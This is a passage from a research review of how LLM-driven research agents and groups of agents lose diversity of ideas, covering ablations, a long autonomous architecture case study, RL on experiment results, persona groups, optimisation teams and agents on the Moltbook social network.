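The table shows the results of using these parts separately and together. The last column is the fall in the number of semantic clusters between iterations 60 and 300.

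| Version | In-loop gain, relative to the ordinary loop | Share of gain on the audit metric | Fall in semantic clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 100% | 44% | 68% |
| Category weights only | 99% | 58% | 46% |
| Memory only | 98% | 61% | 39% |
| Audit gate only | 95% | 67% | 55% |
| Category weights and memory | 99% | 71% | 28% |
| All of DAPS | 98% | 79% | 21% |

The audit gate alone raised transfer from 44% to 67%, although the agent still lost more than half of its clusters. Much of the overfitting can therefore be avoided without keeping the search varied, so overfitting and narrowing are partly separate problems. However, category weights and memory together raised transfer to 71% without using the audit metric, and they reduced in-loop gain very little. Because this version optimised the in-loop metric almost as far as the ordinary loop did, weaker optimisation cannot explain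 its better transfer, though it could have explained the result for random draws.

This is also the best evidence that the narrowing was mode collapse rather than what the task required. If only small optimiser adjustments could still improve the systems by iteration 300, forcing the agent to try other things should have lowered the in-loop gain substantially. The gain fell by only 1% or 2%, and the results on the audit tests were much better.

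The ablation fits the proposed causes less well. He et al. predicted that memory would reduce the loss of clusters only modestly, because it doesn't change the model's preference for certain categories, and that category weights would reduce it more. Instead, memory reduced the loss more than category weights did. The cluster count somewhat favours memory, since both depend on how similar the descriptions are, but the result still gives little support to the idea that the model's initial preferences are the main cause.

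A memory can also be too long. When it stored 500 edits instead of 200, the share of the gain that transferred on the instruction-tuning task fell from 80% to 74%. The researchers attribute the drop to the loss of useful returns to earlier kinds of edit.

### Habits of the workflow and habits of the model

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, a case study by Aon Safdar and Mohamed Saadeldin posted the same month, examines how much of an agent's caution comes from its instructions. In a single run, a model worked for about ten weeks as the only researcher on a project. It had to design an image classifier whose attention mechanism could relate the features computed from an image but not different places in the image. The agent ran roughly a hundred experiments, one at a time, and logged its reasons and results. If an experiment beat the current best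 design, it became the new best. Otherwise, the agent undid the change.

Safdar and Saadeldin point out that this rule is a form of hill climbing, a search method that accepts only changes that improve the score. If two changes each lower accuracy by 0.1 points alone but raise it by 0.5 points together, the agent discards each one and never tests the combination. It also can't develop two different designs in parallel. Any model that followed these rules would appear incremental, even if it proposed adventurous ideas.

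The run also illustrates how quickly easy improvements can run out. The first experiment added 21.4 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, about 80% of everything the agent gained on that dataset. The success rate and the size of the gains then fell:

| Experiments | Accepted | Average gain when accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 4 of 6 | 5.71 points |
| 7–13 | 5 of 7 | 0.32 points |
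| 14–42 | 6 of 29 | 0.17 points |

During this period, only 2 of 42 proposals changed the code, and the rest changed settings. The humans then gave the agent access to research papers, told it to base its proposals on them, and explicitly allowed it to change the code. After that, 16 of 21 proposals changed the code. The model itself had not changed, so the workflow clearly affected what kind of idea the agent proposed, although permission to change the code may explain much of the increase. Excluding the very first experiment, the average gain per accepted proposal fell from 0.29 to 0.19 points.

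Some habits seemed to come from the model itself. After a bold idea failed, the agent returned to small changes for several experiments, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt. When it searched the literature, it kept choosing the same well-known papers. Late in the project, a new attention block raised accuracy slightly. The agent's next five proposals were all variations on that block, and all of them failed. During this stretch, the agent repeatedly wrote in its notes that it needed a fundamentally different approach.

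Safdar and Saadeldin conclude that the workflow caused most of the incremental behaviour, but they base this on their reading of one log and didn't run the same model under different rules. The effects of the workflow and the model are also harder to separate than they appear, because the workflow required the agent to reread its log, including its failures, at the start of every session. A model that seems risk-averse after a failure might behave differently if it never read about the failure.

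The DAPS experiments test part of their claim more directly. Changing only the workflow, with the same model, kept the search much more varied, roughly as the case study would predict. The case study also suggests why an agent should sometimes return to old ideas. Removing mixup, a method that trains on blends of images, raised accuracy by 0.68 points on the first dataset, but restoring a mild version raised it by 0.77 points on the next, harder dataset.

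### When research results train the model

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, compared a loop that leaves the model's weights unchanged with one that uses experimental results to train the model. They built software that turns written ideas into code and runs the experiments, and applied it to the problems of training a small language model faster and improving the reinforcement learning of a 1.5-billion-parameter math model.

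In the version without training, a model proposed 50 or 80 ideas in each of ten rounds. At first, half were variants of successful ideas and half had to be completely different from a sample of earlier ones. The share of new ideas then shrank. Changes to existing settings made up 4% to 41% of all ideas, depending on the model and the problem, much less than the 74% share made up by optimiser and schedule edits in the late pretraining runs of He and colleagues.

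The instruction to propose something different may explain this, but selection may too, because Si and colleagues counted every idea, not just the accepted ones. Their other category, algorithmic ideas, also covers anything that needs new code, so it could hide a lot of repetition. Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better results over the ten rounds, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to stop improving early.

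Unlike the other studies, they also compared search with independent calls. On the language-model problem, three rounds of search with GPT-5 found better ideas than the same number of independent samples. They could also have compared how varied the two sets of ideas were, but they report only which set contained the better result.

The narrowing was much clearer when they trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on the results. Before training, 51 of 128 sampled ideas for the language-model problem were one of two stock suggestions, swapping one standard normalisation layer for another or averaging the model's weights over recent steps. After 68 rounds of training, 119 of 128 were. The count covers every idea the model produced, so selection can't explain the increase. However, 40% of the model's ideas were already one of these two before any loop began.

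The reward gives a good reason for this. It was one divided by the loss, or zero if the experiment failed to run. An idea that left the loss at its baseline of 3.255 would earn 0.307. The best idea from the separate search, with a loss of 3.141, would earn only 0.318. If it failed to run one time in ten, its average reward would be 0.287, lower than the reward for changing nothing. The average reward rose during training, from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best reward in each round showed no clear upward trend. Si and colleagues tried adding a penalty for similar ideas but saw no clear benefit in the first rounds, so they stopped those runs early.

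### Whether a narrower search finds less

Some research suggests that a good search works by narrowing. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to improve solutions to eight tasks, such as finding a short route through 60 cities or a formula that fits some data. In each of 30 rounds, a model received some of the best solutions so far and proposed ten new ones. The strongest models made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated on one region of possible solutions. Weaker ones kept producing quite different solutions without improving on them.

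The average novelty of a model's solutions didn't predict its final score, and most improvements came in the early rounds. When Zhang and colleagues replaced some of a strong model's proposals with a weaker model's, results got worse, most clearly on the route and packing tasks. The study tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

These findings are compatible with those of He and colleagues, whose ordinary loop also had the highest in-loop gain on every task and showed harm only on the audit tests. When a search looks for a short route through 60 cities, its score is the route's length, which is exactly what the user wants to reduce, so the search can narrow safely once it has found a good region. But a research loop usually optimises a stand-in for what its users want.

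Comparisons of whole research agents are more favourable to variety. *FML-bench* (2025) found that, with the same underlying model, agents that explored more widely tended to get better results. When the agent stayed the same and the model changed, diversity was not decisive. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) cites *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) for the claim that the variety of an agent's ideas also predicts its score on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks. Agents that differ in variety usually differ in other ways too, such as how they search, so these comparisons are weaker evidence about cause than the DAPS ablation.

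Agentic work on ideas doesn't always narrow them. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model covered more kinds of research after it was trained to develop proposals. Its coverage rose from 0.738 to 0.943 on a scale where 1 is the maximum, or about 1.4 more effective categories out of seven. The training sometimes swapped in an unfamiliar action during early exploration, and coverage was 0.099 lower without these swaps. So training can widen the range of research ideas if the method rewards or forces exploration, whereas the reward that Si and colleagues used favoured safe repetition. However, this model only proposed research and didn't have to make its experiments run.

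In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of ideas for new products, an agent revised its own ideas twice to make them bolder. The revision greatly reduced their diversity, contrary to the researchers' expectations. The loop had no metric and discarded no ideas, so selection by score can't be the cause. The revised ideas had a mean pairwise embedding distance of 0.575, compared with 0.739 when a person chose each problem and an agent proposed the solution. The person's choices may account for much of that difference, because different problems lead to different products even if the model always solves a given problem the same way.

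## Groups of agents working together

In most of these loops, one agent read only its own earlier work and its test results. In a group, agents also read one another's work. This can make an unusual idea less likely to appear, although developers often hope it will produce more ideas. Suppose such an idea has a 10% chance of appearing in any one agent's answer. If three agents work separately, there is a 27% chance that at least one proposes it. If they speak in turn, and each later agent has an 80% chance of taking up the first speaker's idea instead of offering its own, the chance falls to about 14%. Giving agents different roles should help, because each role makes different ideas likely, but agents that run on the same model also share its tendencies.

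Even when discussion leads the agents in each group to agree, it makes separate groups more alike only if it pulls them towards the same ideas. Suppose each agent has a 60% chance of favouring approach A and a 40% chance of favouring approach B. If every group adopts its first speaker's approach, 60% of groups choose A, the same share as among single agents. If the groups vote instead, the share rises to 65% for groups of three and 71% for groups of seven.

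### Research proposals from groups of personas

In April 2026, Chen and colleagues published a study of such groups. Usually, three agents running on DeepSeek-V3 discussed a machine-learning topic for four rounds, and one of them wrote a research proposal in the fifth. The study ran 50 separate sessions on each of 20 topics for each setting, and produced over 10,000 proposals in total. The agents had different personas, which are instructions to write as a certain kind of person. The table compares five kinds of group.

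| Group | Personas | Vendi Score, all topics together | Overall quality (out of 10) | Workability (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | First-year PhD students | 8.08 | 7.88 | 7.95 |
| Leader-led | An expert leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 8.03 | 6.43 |
| Vertical | A senior, a mid-career and a first-year researcher | 6.08 | 8.32 | 6.43 |
| Naive | Senior researchers without separate roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 7.03 |
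| Interdisciplinary | Experts in AI, biology and medicine | 4.65 | 8.50 | 6.42 |

The interdisciplinary groups kept proposing multi-scale models of synaptic plasticity with a clinical use when the topic was neuroscience. The student groups proposed work on memory replay in the hippocampus, attention, and alternatives to the standard training algorithm for neural networks. Chen and colleagues attribute the narrowing to structural coupling, in which agents converge as they respond to one another and the group explores less.

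The paper calls the differences in quality modest because the range is only 0.62 points on a ten-point scale. But scores within each kind of group varied so little that the gap between the student and interdisciplinary groups is about 1.5 standard deviations. The interdisciplinary proposals also scored higher for novelty (8.02 against 6.48), although as a set they were the least varied. DeepSeek-V3, which had written the proposals, also judged them, rating 60 from each kind of group.

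The Vendi Scores in the table also exaggerate the student groups' advantage. They pool all 1,000 proposals, so they reflect differences between topics as well as within them. The interdisciplinary groups included a biologist and a medical researcher whatever the topic, so a proposal about robotics and one about optimisation could both end up with a clinical application. Within a single topic, the average score was 2.76 for the student groups and 2.20 for the interdisciplinary ones, which reduces the students' advantage from 74% to 25%.

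### More agents

Chen and colleagues also varied the group size from three agents to seven. The Vendi Score divided by the number of agents fell from 1.03 to 0.47, which they interpret as a steep loss of efficiency.

| Agents | Vendi Score within a topic | Score per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.09 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 3.22 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 3.24 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 3.37 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 3.32 | 0.47 |

The score rose by 7%, and it rose on 17 of the 20 topics. If group size had made no difference, the score would have stayed at 3.09 and the ratio would still have fallen to 0.44. The ratio is also hard to interpret because each score comes from 50 proposals by 50 separate groups, not from one idea per agent. Adding agents therefore increased variety slightly, but the gain was small for the number of agents added.

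### Leaders, seniority and shared conversation

A leader seems to narrow the range of a group's proposals. Within topics, leader-led groups scored 2.29, compared with 3.09 for groups of senior researchers without a leader, and the gap remained at lower and higher temperatures. However, another of the paper's tables implies a score of only 1.66 for what seems to be the same leaderless setting. A different model, GPT-5.1, received almost exactly that score in another experiment, so the data may have been mixed up. The 1.66 is probably the mistake, since new runs of the leaderless groups at other temperatures scored about 3.4.

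The transcripts show how a leader might have this effect. In about 61% of leader-led sessions, a collaborator opened with a deferential phrase such as "building on", and phrases of disagreement appeared in fewer than 1%. However, the prompt included an instruction for collaborators to follow the leader's assignments, so their deference is partly obedience to that instruction. Hierarchy also can't explain why the interdisciplinary groups had the lowest score in the main comparison, since they had no leader.

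Seniority alone didn't narrow the proposals. When senior and junior personas worked in the same flat structure, the senior groups' proposals were slightly more varied (3.02 against 2.89). Whether the prompts gave directions or invited exploration made no clear difference to variety. Chen and colleagues conclude that expertise narrows ideas only in combination with hierarchy. This fits the results for the leader-led groups, but it also means the student groups ranking first in the main comparison doesn't show that junior personas are more varied in general.

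Within a session, the agents' contributions grew more varied over the rounds of discussion, while the group's overall direction settled. But the finished proposals from 50 separate sessions on the same topic were usually only as varied as two or three completely different proposals would be. Both can happen if each group explores many details of the same familiar direction.

One common remedy is to have the agents write down their ideas before they read anyone else's. In the main experiments, this blind writing made the start of discussions more varied. In a controlled test, however, it did not make the finished proposals more varied. With senior personas, the diversity score was 2.67 after blind writing and 3.13 when the agents could read the whole conversation from the start, and blind writing scored lower on all 20 topics. With student personas, the scores were almost equal (2.20 and 2.24).

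A possible reason is that blind writing starts every session with the model's most typical ideas, whereas in an open conversation an unusual first remark can lead the whole group away from them. With GPT-5.1, blind writing did beat the ordinary discussion format (2.53 against 1.66), but full visibility again did best (2.82). These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that denser communication always causes convergence.

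### Structure or model

Chen and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity comes mainly from the structure of the interaction rather than the model. To check this, they ran the three agents on different models, with one each on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They write that the ranking of the groups stayed the same, but their figures show the interdisciplinary groups moving from last place to first.

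| Group | Score with one model | Score with three models |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 2.76 | 2.64 |
| Leader-led | 2.29 | 2.62 |
| Interdisciplinary | 2.20 | 2.94 |

The mixed groups covered only five topics, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. In a test on all 20 topics, the student groups' score rose from 2.76 to 3.40 when models were mixed, with increases on 19 topics. This is fairly good evidence that mixing models can widen a group's range of ideas. It doesn't show that the mixture itself is responsible, because no group ran entirely on GPT-4o or Claude, and one of those models might have produced more varied ideas on its own.

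Changing the model that all the agents share can matter as much as changing the group's structure. In interdisciplinary groups, GPT-5.1 scored 1.66, while the paper gives two scores for DeepSeek-V3, 2.20 and 3.09. Even with the lower score, the gap between the models (0.54) is about as large as the gap between DeepSeek's student and interdisciplinary groups (0.56). With student personas, the two models scored nearly the same. The evidence therefore supports a joint effect of model and structure, but not the claim that structure matters more.

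A bigger problem is that no group was compared with a single agent given the same number of model calls. Chen and colleagues measured the proposals of single models to compare the models, and they wrote a prompt for an agent that discusses a topic alone, but their comparisons of structure, size and communication all use groups of at least three. The DeepSeek groups in the last table would all have widened the range of ideas if 50 matched single agents had scored 2.0, but would all have narrowed it if those agents had scored 5.0.

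Chen and colleagues also studied idea generation, which they contrast with goal-directed tasks such as deep research, where an agent gathers and combines evidence to meet an objective. The claim at issue is about goal-directed tasks, but their groups of agents had no score to improve and no tests to pass. The results can therefore help show whether agents converge by reading one another's output, but not whether a goal adds to the effect.

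### Teams with a score to improve

*The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026), a smaller study, tested goal-directed teams on 11 optimisation problems, such as packing circles or finding a short route, in which a program scores every solution. Teams either ran on one model or combined Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study compared them with four single-agent methods that had the same budget.

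When agents read one another's complete solutions, the average distance between their solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229 within one round. This convergence would be harmless if the agents were adopting the best solution. To test this, Ann and colleagues compared each team's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the score of the same models working independently.

| Arrangement | Change in score, one model | Change in score, three models |
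|---|---|---|
| Each agent revises the previous agent's solution | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| One agent solves, another reviews, a third refines | +0.044 | −0.035 |
| Debate | +0.012 | −0.078 |
| Independent solutions, then a synthesis | +0.012 | +0.016 |

Reading full solutions helped teams whose agents shared a model and hurt mixed teams. This suggests that some of the lost variety was useful, though the effects are small and most conditions had only five runs per problem. Mixed teams' scores also had more room to fall, because the best of three independent solutions is usually better when the models have different strengths. In a fifth arrangement, agents planned before acting, which lowered scores for both kinds of team.

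Working independently kept the agents' proposals varied, but not necessarily the final result. On five of seven problems, the agent that wrote the synthesis copied the best proposal at least 80% of the time, so a user who ran the team repeatedly might still get much the same solution each time.

Most of the benefit of mixing models came from one problem, the Erdős problem. Mixing raised the average score by 0.188 across three problems, but by only 0.014 without that one. GPT-4o gave the same trivial solution to the Erdős problem in every run, and that solution happened to score 0.71, while the other two models scored below 0.15. A mixed team can therefore gain even if one of its models always gives the same answer, as long as that answer differs from the other models' answers.

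Criticism helped when a fault was easy to find. In a knapsack problem, where the chosen items must stay under a weight limit, debating teams that mixed models produced a valid solution in all ten runs, while single-model teams did so in two of ten. In a problem that required a set of numbers with no three evenly spaced, mixed teams succeeded in none of ten runs and single-model teams in six. A critic can easily suggest removing a heavy item, but it has to search many combinations to find three evenly spaced numbers.

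On average, no team beat the best single-agent baseline. Ann and colleagues directly compared groups with single agents working toward a goal, but only on the quality of their solutions. They don't report whether final solutions varied more or less across repeated runs of a team than across repeated runs of one agent.

### Agents on a social network

Experiments like these last a few rounds, but on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, people set up agents and leave them to post and reply for weeks. In September 2026, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues analysed 13.5 million posts and comments from the site in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, concentrating on 30,076 agents that posted regularly.

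The study measured semantic collapse, the gradual narrowing of what agents write, in two main ways. The first was the mean pairwise embedding distance among an agent's own posts and comments in a week. The second was the distance from each item to the five most similar ones by other agents that week. The same figures for Reddit users served as a human baseline.

| Measure | Moltbook agents | Reddit users |
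|---|---|---|
| Distance within one account's weekly output | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Distance from the most similar items by others | 0.32 | 0.50 |

Over an agent's first four weeks, the distance within its own output fell by about 0.013 a week, or roughly 0.04 in total. Reddit users showed no such decline. Older agents were also less varied than newer ones in the same calendar week, so a change that affected the whole site at once, such as a model update, can't explain the decline. But the decline is small compared with the 0.30 gap between agents and Reddit users, most of which was there from the start.

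Of the agents that Lai and colleagues could follow for at least four weeks, 65% became less varied, and only 45% moved closer to other agents. The evidence that agents repeat themselves is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they converge on one another. An agent that rereads its own record might become less varied even when working alone, as in the research loops, and the study had no isolated agents for comparison. The Reddit baseline also favors people, because they move between many communities, while an owner may give an agent a single subject.

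About 13% of the agents ranked in the top fifth on both measures. To learn what their owners did, Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners of more and less novel agents and surveyed 53 owners of relatively distinctive ones. One owner avoided giving his agent a narrow task and talked with it at length about books, which he described as giving it "a library card". Another started with the topic of food affordability and added finance when the agent's replies became repetitive. An artist gave an agent material on theology, an invented religion and the biology of slugs, and advised others to feed their agents something that isn't about AI.

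How often owners intervened made little difference to how varied their agents' output was. In the survey, owners of agents with more varied output were more likely than owners of less varied agents to judge their agent by its originality (69% against 39%). Their latest change was also more likely to involve the model settings, tools or sources of information (13 of 33 owners, against 1 of 17). Owners of less varied agents more often changed the agent's memory or stored context. The groups are small, the comparisons are exploratory, and some owners may have written posts themselves.

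An experiment by Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), cited by Lai and colleagues, gives better evidence that people can keep a group varied. AI-only networks started out creative but lost diversity over repeated rounds, while networks that combined people and AI stayed diverse. Material from outside the group may matter more than instructions to be different. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) used prompts that told agents to keep their ideas distinct from the other lines of discussion, and Lai and colleagues report that closed groups converged despite a range of remedies.

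Novel agents may also lead other agents to write more varied posts. In weeks when a Moltbook community had a larger share of novel agents, the other agents there wrote slightly more varied posts. The estimate was positive in all six versions of the analysis but clearly above zero in only two, and the association could instead reflect outside events that influenced everyone in a community.

The owners' goals varied too. One used his agent to promote his business and paid little attention to what it wrote. Its output was less varied than that of about three quarters of the agents. Another had his agent write investment analysis in a strict format, with a current event, a historical precedent, a philosophical idea and a question in every post. He valued perspectives he hadn't considered, and the agent ranked above 98% of the others for the variety of its own output. Two cases can't establish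 how goals affect variety, but the second shows that an agent with a fixed purpose and format can still produce unusually varied content.
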